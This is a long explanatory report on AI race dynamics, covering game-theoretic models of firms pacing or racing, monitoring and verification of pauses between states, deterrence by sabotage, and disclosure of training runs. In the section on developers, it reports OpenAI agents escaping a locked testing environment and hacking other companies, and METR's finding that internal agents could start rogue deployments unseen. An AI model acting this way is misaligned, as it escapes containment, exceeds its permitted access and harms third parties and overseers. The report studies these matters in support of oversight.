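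| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing isn't |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together rather than pacing together. If the hazard is below this limit, both prefer to race. The upper limit is the extra growth that one firm gets from racing while its rival's path stays the same. Faster safety progress lowers both limits and so favours pacing.

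The firm ahead also loses its lead by pacing. In the pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it has caught up, while the firm ahead advances no faster than the threshold or pauses until the threshold catches up. If the technology is already too far above the threshold, the firm ahead would rather keep its lead and accept the risk.

### The longest lag that pacing can survive

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that an internal model stays hidden for a fixed lag L before its developer deploys it. Each firm knows its own current capability but sees its rival's only as it was L units of time ago. Each paces until it sees that the other has stopped pacing, then races forever. A firm that secretly starts to race can therefore advance at full speed for a time L before its rival reacts. It gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which the rival can never close because both then develop at the same speed.

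Their Proposition 4 gives the consequences:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms can't sustain pacing at any lag.
- If it is at least that high, but the actual hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than a critical value L*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, they can sustain pacing at every lag.

The proposition also establishes that joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag when the firms start level.

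The following calculation is an illustration of the paper's formula, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = 0.5 and a constant hazard of 0.8 above the threshold. Payoffs count from the date when models developed today reach the market, because nothing a firm does now can change its profits before then. If both firms pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and they face no hazard, so

value of pacing = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4

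If one firm secretly races, its own progress adds 2 to its profit growth and its rival's slower progress subtracts 0.5. After discounting at 3 and allowing for the hazard of 0.8, the value of each moment's profit shrinks at a rate of 3 + 0.8 − 1.5 = 2.3. Once the rival reacts and races too, it subtracts 1 instead of 0.5, and the rate becomes 2.8. The value of cheating is therefore

B(L) = (1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8

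The first term is the profit before the rival reacts and the second is the profit afterwards. Pacing is sustainable if B(L) is at most 0.4, which means

0.4348 − 0.0776 × e^(−2.3L) ≤ 0.4

e^(−2.3L) ≥ 0.448

L ≤ 0.349

The critical lag is therefore about 0.35. During a lag of that length, a secret racer builds a lead of about 0.175, which makes its profit 42% higher than under pacing. If firms could gain more than this before anyone noticed, pacing would break down. The lag is not in years, because the unit of time is arbitrary and a discount rate of 3 a year would make the firms unrealistically impatient.

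The critical lag changes quickly with the hazard:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

The longest lag at which firms still pace is also sensitive to the speed of safety progress, g. With a hazard of 0.8, that lag falls to 0.15 if g is 0.4, while firms pace at any lag if g is 0.6. Observation matters most at intermediate risk, because firms race when the danger is small even if they see everything, and prefer to pace when it is large enough even if they could cheat unseen.

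In this model, a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, because its rival then knows the firm would gain little by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the company could shorten the delay before a rival sees this progress. The firm then gains by visibly holding back, as a price leader does.

### Why racing survives good observation

At intermediate risk, both firms prefer pacing to racing, and they could sustain pacing if they observed each other perfectly. Yet racing remains an equilibrium, because a firm that slows down alone keeps the race safe only until its rival catches up and pushes the technology past the threshold.

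Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same α, β, r and g, in which the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold and the effective hazard is 0.9. One firm is on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it races immediately, it gets 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then keeps racing, it gets only 0.3396. But it would get about 0.370 if the rival paced after catching up. Whether slowing down is more profitable than racing therefore depends on what the rival will do later, which the firm can't determine from the rival's current speed alone, even if it observes that speed perfectly.

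Each firm here wants to pace if it expects its rival to pace, and to race only if it expects its rival to race, whereas a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would race either way. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) objects to describing the AI race as such a dilemma. On Fudenberg and Koh's account, the objection holds at intermediate risk, where firms need both a reason to expect restraint and a way to check it. At low risk, firms race even though they could see each other pace.

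When the hazard is above the upper limit and there is no lag, racing is not an equilibrium because a firm that is ahead would slow down even against a rival that always races. While it is ahead, its own speed determines the risk, so it gains some safety by spending a short time on the threshold. Two firms that are exactly level can't reduce the risk this way, because if one slows down, the other takes the lead and the hazard stays the same. This is why joint racing is an equilibrium even at high risk in Proposition 4, which starts with the firms level.

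### More than two firms

The results on lags cover only two firms. Pacing would probably be harder to sustain with more firms, because if even one can hide its work for long enough, it has a reason to cheat, and the others then have a reason to race.

Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous depends on the model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they do when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds the opposite when players don't know how much unsafe activity would cause a disaster. In this model, the main danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. However, the most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be equilibria. If something similar holds for pacing, making the most reckless firm visible would help more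 than making the average firm more open.

### Uncertain risk and uncertain safety

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models assume that the firms know the hazard and agree about it. In the pacing example, a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would think racing was better for everyone, even if its rival estimated it at 0.8 and each could see everything the other did. Observing each other's capabilities better wouldn't resolve that disagreement, though it might help if the firms also saw evidence about the danger.

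Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms sometimes delay entering a market to learn from a rival's experience whether the technology is safe. They also find the opposite problem, where firms deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first. This is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

It also matters whether stopping ends the danger. In *Racing to Ruin* it does. In the July 2026 version of that paper, Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard that remains after both firms have stopped. A firm then stops only when

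growth in its profit ≤ increase in the hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

Suppose profit growth is 0.5 and the discount rate is 0.1. If the hazard is 0.2 and rising by 0.2 per unit of technology, the right side is 0.67, which exceeds profit growth, so the firm stops. If the hazard is 0.4 and rising just as fast, the right side is only 0.4, so the firm continues. It has less to lose because it may not survive anyway. Seeing a rival stop would do little to restrain firms in that position.

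*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also treats safety progress as public, steady and independent of what the firms do. In practice, the companies do much of the safety research themselves and may disagree about how far it has come. If one company thinks the threshold has moved further than its rival thinks it has, it could appear to be cheating while believing that it is pacing. If, in the worked example, a false alarm occurs on average once every two units of time and makes both firms race forever, the longest lag at which they can sustain pacing falls from 0.35 to about 0.29, because pacing is worth less when it may end by mistake.

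The model also assumes that an internal AI system brings neither profit nor risk before deployment. If hidden systems speed up research, a secret racer could build a bigger lead in the same time, and the critical lag would be shorter. If they can cause a disaster before release, a secret racer would face the danger sooner, which might make cheating less attractive.

### Racing as the punishment

Pacing at intermediate risk depends on the threat that a firm will race once it discovers cheating. The threat is credible in one sense, since racing is a firm's best response to a rival it expects to race. But the punishment hurts both firms. In the worked example, racing from the threshold is worth 0.357 to each, compared with 0.4 for pacing, so after a breach they might prefer to forgive it and resume pacing. If a firm expected its rival to keep pacing even after a breach, it would get 0.435 from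 cheating, and pacing could not be sustained.

The threat of racing can also support agreements that are less safe than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that at intermediate risk, for some profit and discount rates, both firms can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one racing above the threshold while the other waits. The penalty for breaking the pattern is endless racing. Firms that watch each other closely and cooperate might therefore choose this more profitable but more dangerous arrangement.

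Some evidence suggests that people race when their rivals do, as players did in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han. But those players gave up nothing up front by copying an unsafe rival, so the result is weak evidence that a company would start a race if it expected racing to leave it worse off.

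## Agreements between states: detecting a secret advance in time to respond

A government can make its own AI companies slow down, but not those in a rival country. The risk of slowing down alone depends on how soon the rival would catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates this time and then works out how long two countries could sustain a joint pause that either might break in secret.

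### How long a lead lasts if the leader halts

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it picks up from the leader's work. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, each month, while diffusion closes a fixed share, δ, of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is G, then

u = δG / a

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

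Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower is six months behind. It keeps pace by gaining 16.7 points a month, of which 13.3 come from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Once the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so its progress slows. After six months the follower is still 31 points behind, and it needs six more months to catch up, so the six-month lead lasts 12 months. If the follower had kept pace entirely through its own research, it would have caught up in six months.

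Gan inferred the amount of diffusion rather than measuring it, by calculating how much would reconcile the six-month lead with the 12-month catch-up time. Both of those numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simple version above, diffusion accounts for 80% of the follower's progress. This share depends heavily on the lead. With the same catch-up time, it would be 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month one. In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and AI speeds up research, diffusion starts at 81%.

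### How much China gains by following

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. The calculation starts from a finding by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American companies had about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimated that distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, because Chinese companies can also buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, hear about new methods, and gain from stolen secrets.

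The estimate of the current gap is firmer than the estimate of 13 to 14 months, which rests on scarcer evidence, including DeepSeek's experiments with distillation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts the current gap at about six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. But such comparisons use released models, and ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies keep their best models internal for longer. ChinaTalk's 13 to 14 months is an estimate of how far behind China would be without American work to follow, whereas Gan's 12 months is for a follower to reach a leader that had stopped.

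If following is worth this much, a country might slow the release of its models without losing its lead. ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back each new model for six more months of testing. Chinese companies would then wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between the best released models might hardly change. The gap in internal models might even widen, because American research would continue at full speed. For the same reason, ChinaTalk doesn't count release delays as pacing.

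The argument has weak points. A delay blocks only what Chinese companies learn from released models, not what they learn from spies and talkative researchers. American companies are also trying to stop distillation without delaying releases. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, although it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards work, a delay would prevent less. But they may work poorly for programming, because a model's actions stay visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a rival can check copied work by running tests.

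A release delay also keeps other governments from seeing the newest models. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, firms found it harder to sustain pacing the longer their internal models stayed hidden. Delaying releases to protect a lead could therefore make a later agreement more difficult.

Some early evidence shows what happens when a follower loses its sources. An American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres took effect on 19 November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Zhipu had missed the planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because of safeguards against distillation. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power.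 This information comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has denied that distillation explains its recent model's performance.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to hurt sooner, and the loss of computing power to affect mainly the long training runs behind flagship models. As a rough comparison, the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model rises from 12 months to 14.9 if diffusion is halved, and to 13.3 if the growth of its research capacity is halved.

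Even a longer lead may not persuade a government to slow down. Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from anyone. Qian thinks fear of China no longer depends entirely on the measured gap. Similarly, the United States kept building missiles after satellites had shown that it was ahead.

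Even on Gan's favourable figures, a leader that pauses alone has to restart within 12 months or lose its lead. A joint pause removes this limit. In Gan's scenario, racing carries an 80% chance of a global catastrophe, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces it to 29%, and a 24-month joint pause reduces it to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing the technology ends the danger from both countries' programmes. If the other country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes too, the joint pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

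### What it takes to deter a secret advance

Gan models the agreement as a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. The table gives one country's payoff before it pays for monitoring.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the technology at 4. If only one country advances, it gets full control; otherwise, each expects half. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing the technology reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, while a country that advances secretly as its rival pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever its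 rival does, so both advance and end up with 1.

With monitoring, evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. If a finding comes in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1. The threat to restart is credible because waiting would give that country only 0.6. If q is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

q × 1.0 + (1 − q) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

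q ≥ 0.7/2.2 = 32%

Such a low chance is enough because a cheater gains only 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught.

Being caught in time means being caught within the response window, the period in which a secret advance can still be answered effectively. For a cheating follower, Gan sets this equal to its catch-up time, minus any time the leader needs to restart. With a window of 12 months and an immediate restart,

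1 − e^(−12m) = 0.32

m ≈ 0.032

At that rate, a finding takes 31 months on average, much longer than the window.

This is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, which is more than the countries would pay for. Monitoring at a rate of m findings a month costs each country 27m, and pausing together is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27 = 0.056. Even at that rate, they would catch only about half of secret advances in time.

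A finding is also useless if a government misjudges it or has no reply ready. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. It treated collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. In 1908, the British Admiralty learned of Germany's early orders but misjudged how much they mattered.

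### Why the agreement runs out of time

During a joint pause, both countries stop improving their AI but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months but research capacity doubles only every year, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The later the follower starts to cheat, the faster it catches up and the less time the leader has to respond. Deterring the follower from cheating late in the pause therefore takes more monitoring. The table shows this for a pause planned to last 36 months.

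| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1 to each country, so both stop supporting the agreement when it is worth less than that. This happens at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. Neither country has cheated by then, and a comparison of their AI would show the same gap as on the first day.

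The agreement's life changes a good deal with the inputs:

| Change to Gan's main example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
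| The follower keeps pace without diffusion | It can't begin |

The last row qualifies the case for cutting China off from American work. A follower that depends on diffusion slows down when cut off. But if it learns to keep pace through its own research, a six-month lead gives the leader only six months to respond, less than the 6.9 months an agreement needs. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months. Agreements between near equals therefore depend most on cheap monitoring.

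Gan's clock runs only because computing power keeps growing, so a pause that also froze each country's stock of chips would stop it. But inspectors would then have to check for new chips as well as for secret training.

### How much to make of month 18.9

The date is illustrative. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control. Gan also chose the risks in the game, the cost of monitoring and the 12-month response window for the leader if it cheats. If the leader's window shrinks as computing power grows, and a cheating leader needs only 12 months' progress at its original full speed for a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead.

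The risks matter even more. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% after a full joint pause and 80% in a race, compared with 10% and 40% in the game. With the simulated figures, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheating follower go ahead than restart. No amount of monitoring can deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive, so cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the technology is much less dangerous, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%, the countries gain too little from pausing, and cooperation ends almost immediately.

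Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position once its rival overtakes it, but in the simulation, overtaking doesn't win the race. A follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, yet even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it still finishes first, at month 39.6. So cheating is as valuable as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation.

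Gan's game has no false alarms, which would presumably make an agreement harder to sustain, as they did in the pacing example with two firms. The game also has only one round, and countries that expected to renew the agreement many times might find it easier to cooperate. Even when monitoring is good enough to sustain an agreement, both countries racing is still an equilibrium.

### Knowing one's own companies

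Gan treats each country as a single player that knows what its own AI programme is doing. In practice, companies do most of the work, and a government may not know what they are training. *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon of the American research institute RAND, includes this problem in a two-stage model. In the first stage, each state chooses how much oversight to impose on its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. The second stage is repeated until one state reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI). In each period, a state can comply with an agreement, race openly, or pretend to comply while racing covertly.

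A state can't prove to a rival what it doesn't know itself, so a government that wants restraint has to build oversight first. Sytsma and Moon suggest registers of computing power, licences, facility audits and compulsory incident reports. A rival can learn little from the silence of a country without such institutions, as with the firm that could not prove its research progress.

Each state also has to believe that the other will do the same. Oversight is costly, and it is wasted if the rival stays opaque. Two states that both prefer verified restraint may therefore never build the means to verify it. According to RAND, the state that finds transparency more costly determines whether restraint is possible. This gives a state a reason to help its rival set up oversight, for example by paying for technical assistance or sharing a monitoring system.

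Fear of catastrophe partly substitutes for monitoring. A state that expects to suffer from a disaster it might cause has a reason not to cheat even if no one would find out. But it may think its own secret programme is safe and want only to reach AGI first. Deterring that kind of cheating requires detection, which matters less as AGI approaches because little time remains to punish a cheater.

A simple example, which is not from RAND, shows why. Suppose restraint is worth 1 a month to each state, and a state that cheats gains 10 once but loses the benefits of restraint for the rest of the race if its rival finds out. If detection is certain, states comply when they expect the race to last more than another 10 months, but even certain detection can't deter them if they expect it to end sooner. If the chance of detection is one half, they need to expect more than another 20 months.

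In Gan's model, an agreement eventually fails because computing power accumulates, though cheaper monitoring can delay this. In RAND's model, the agreement fails because the states believe the race is nearly over, and better monitoring eventually stops helping. A belief that AGI is close could therefore end an agreement even if the belief is wrong. Sytsma and Moon recommend linking what states receive after AGI arrives to how they behaved before, and setting this up while states can still punish each other for breaking the arrangement. One possibility would be to share the technology's benefits only with states that had complied, but it is hard to see how to enforce that against a state that had cheated and won the race.

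### When openness helps the inspector too much

Gan measures the burden of monitoring by the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think money is the smaller problem, because inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. They object to treating verification as the solution because whatever proves a state's compliance may also reveal its weaknesses.

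In their model, one state might secretly arm, and another might respond by arming itself or going to war. An agreement needs enough transparency for the second state to detect cheating quickly. But if inspections reveal too much that is militarily useful, the second state will do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to deter cheating. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

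Both states often do best when neither has to open itself to inspection. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily follow a ship that took years to build. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only intrusive inspections would have been convincing. Britain feared that such inspections would expose how few supplies it had. In 1933 its navy minister worried that France would see the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop relying on British protection.

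Iraq resisted inspections after the 1991 Gulf War although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The Special Security Office had concealed the programmes and also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. Thorough inspections of the office and the palaces would have helped the United States, which was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not also threatened Saddam's security, the United States could have verified Iraq's disarmament and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less certain because the United States also wanted to remove Saddam.

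AI has features of both kinds of weapon. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a battleship, but from outside, a computer training a new model looks much like one serving customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma for states that want to restrain a military technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. To know what a data centre is doing, inspectors may have to look at the work itself, which could reveal the methods that put the leader ahead.

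Gan's formula illustrates the danger that inspections could help the follower catch up. In the simple version, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. If inspections doubled the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, a follower that cheated would catch up in about 8.2 months. The leader would then need almost 50% more monitoring to deter cheating, and the extra monitoring might leak still more information.

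### Showing less and proving enough

The strongest reply to Coe and Vaynman comes from one of their own cases. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections in their own factories either. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one Soviet production site. It also designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership decided that much of its military's secrecy protected incompetence rather than strength. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

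Both sides knew the agreed inspections could miss some violations. They accepted this because an agreement needs only enough detection to deter cheating, as in Gan's game. The risk an inspection carries depends partly on its design. Sytsma and Moon recommend investing in hardware that could prove facts about a computation without exposing the rest of it.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party inspector that would report only whether a state was complying. Both states would have to trust the inspector, and Iraq had good reason not to. Sometimes states can do without inspections because their own intelligence improves. Negotiations to freeze nuclear missile forces failed in 1964, but the later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement without inspections once satellites could count missiles in fixed silos.

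However, technical progress doesn't always make agreements easier to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can make monitoring more effective but also make the information it gathers more useful to an enemy. An AI system that can recognise an illegal training run in a data centre's records might also be able to work out how a legal one was done.

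### Threatening to sabotage a project one can barely see

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that doesn't need an agreement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, and that states would sabotage any project that came close. If every state expects sabotage, none should try to build it.

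The threat works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can. States can see chips and data centres but not better algorithms, and the performance of DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress might be spread across many sites and come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Spies sent to watch a project could also steal its secrets, so the state being watched might not believe that they were there only to keep the peace.

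A state may lose everything if it misses a rival's real project, and may start a war if it sees one that isn't there. Suppose a rival makes a serious attempt at superintelligence in one year out of ten. An intelligence agency detects 90% of real attempts but also mistakes ordinary activity for an attempt in 10% of the other years. Half of its alarms would then be false. If two countries have agreed to pause, a false alarm may restart the race. Under MAIM, it could lead to an attack on a data centre that was only running commercial services.

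Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in a race to superintelligence whether or not states adopt MAIM. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better for these governments to discuss in advance what would provoke it and to begin with mild measures. This is a reasonable defence of discussing limits, but it doesn't show that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that expects to escape notice has little reason to fear it.

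They also dispute that there would be too little time to respond. They most want to deter fully automated AI research, which they say would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections. Even so, the danger may be obvious for only a short part of that time. In Gan's scenario, going from automated programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts takes 18 months at full speed, but half of the capability gain comes in the last three months.

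Better surveillance would help states see each other's projects, but it might also expose their saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that such surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible, which would leave only open attacks. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes that the great powers rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

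A threat of sabotage also changes what states want their rivals to believe. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to discourage an attack, but a state that fears sabotage wants to appear behind. Being behind is hard to prove, as it is for firms in a patent race. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat will push states to accept inspections, which could provide the proof. But inspections would also show a rival which buildings to attack and how to disable them, and Iraq refused to open its most sensitive sites for much the same reason.

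## What AI developers can show each other about training runs and deployments

AI companies also keep competitors from inspecting their work, but mostly because they fear being copied rather than attacked. As of December 2026, competitors know each other's products well but know little about each other's unreleased models. Several companies have begun to give outside evaluators access, but competitors learn what the evaluators found late or not at all.

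### What competitors can see for themselves

Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do and how people might lose control of them, has published 15 evaluation reports since 2023. It wrote three of them, all on Chinese models, without the developers' involvement, according to the list in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

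Large data centres are also easy to detect. Satellite photographs, building permits and power contracts show roughly how many chips a site can hold and when it will open. A competitor can use this information to estimate how large a training run the owner could carry out, but not to tell whether one has started.

Developers used to publish much more about their methods. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google was still publishing research on how computing and data affect a model's abilities in 2022. They want companies to resume publishing such details and argue that this would barely change who is ahead, because most leading companies already know the general science.

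Competitors usually learn about an unreleased model when its developer chooses to disclose it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) lists several such disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In June, it disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code.

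On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. About 1,200 agents took part, and roughly 95% of them ran an internal research model, according to the American law firm Holland & Knight. The firm also says that OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on its next model, Astra. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own statements.

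### Models that only their developers use

METR has come closest to an outside view of these internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it examined the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies told it how they used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The exercise also showed that four competitors would let the same outsider test their internal models. But METR did the work in February and March, so the results were already one to three months old when published.

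In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubted the strongest could be released safely. The report is based on insiders' accounts, not measurements, but if it is right, anyone judging the two companies by their products would have underestimated both.

The companies' own risk reports fill only part of the gap. METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, in Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. Some of the evidence came from an employee survey, whose sample size and question framing METR criticised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied substantially on unpublished tests and monitoring. A competitor could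 learn from the report how fast Anthropic thought its research was going, but couldn't check whether that was right.

METR has since carried out a second risk exercise, between August and October. It also lists an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October. Such an assessment matters to competitors because a company whose research is speeding up may soon be further ahead than they would expect from its current models.

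### What the law requires

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report the largest training runs to the Commerce Department, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Fist and colleagues find that developers now have no legal duty to disclose most information about their internal research.

State laws require developers to disclose some of this information. By September 2026, three states had frontier AI laws that their sponsors considered the country's strongest, according to the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, and a report whenever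 they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a rule about training runs. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. But the Act mainly covers models offered on the European market, so it reveals little about models that American companies keep internal.

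Two bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would require developers to report more about their internal work. The FRONTIER Act, as Fist and colleagues describe it, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would also require a report when an internal model, without prompting, shows that it can materially accelerate AI research. A government that wants early warning needs this kind of trigger, which depends on what the model can do rather than on when its developer chooses to sell it.

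### How much computing a run used

Competitors who agreed to slow down would need to be able to check each other's claims. A company might have to show that a training run stayed below a compute limit, that the company did no other runs, how capable an internal model is, or which model its customers are using.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the first two in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep a record of each run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would pick some of the saved copies, ask which run each came from, and repeat short stretches of the training to check the record. They would use a register that tracks chips from the factory onward to find out which chips to check.

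Even without such records, the number of chips and the dates of a run set an upper limit on its size. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full capacity, a run would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 11.6 days. In practice, a run might use 40% of that capacity and take 29 days. A ten-day run on these chips must therefore have stayed under the threshold, but a month-long run could have crossed it.

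Electricity use narrows the range. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs 140 megawatts at full load, and a meter shows how close it came to that level. But serving customers also uses electricity, so the meter can't show how much of the work was training.

The training record can settle this, but it also contains the developer's methods and data. The developer could limit the exposure by handing over only a digital fingerprint of each part of the record as that part is made, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the part later. Inspectors then need to see only the parts they pick at random, perhaps on a computer in a building that both sides guard.

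Confidential computing could reduce the exposure further. A chip with this feature hides the model and the data from outsiders while it runs a program, and issues a signed statement of which program it ran. Chipmakers already sell such chips, mostly to customers who don't want a cloud company to read their data. A rival government would want much stronger evidence than these customers do that the owner of the chips had not tampered with them.

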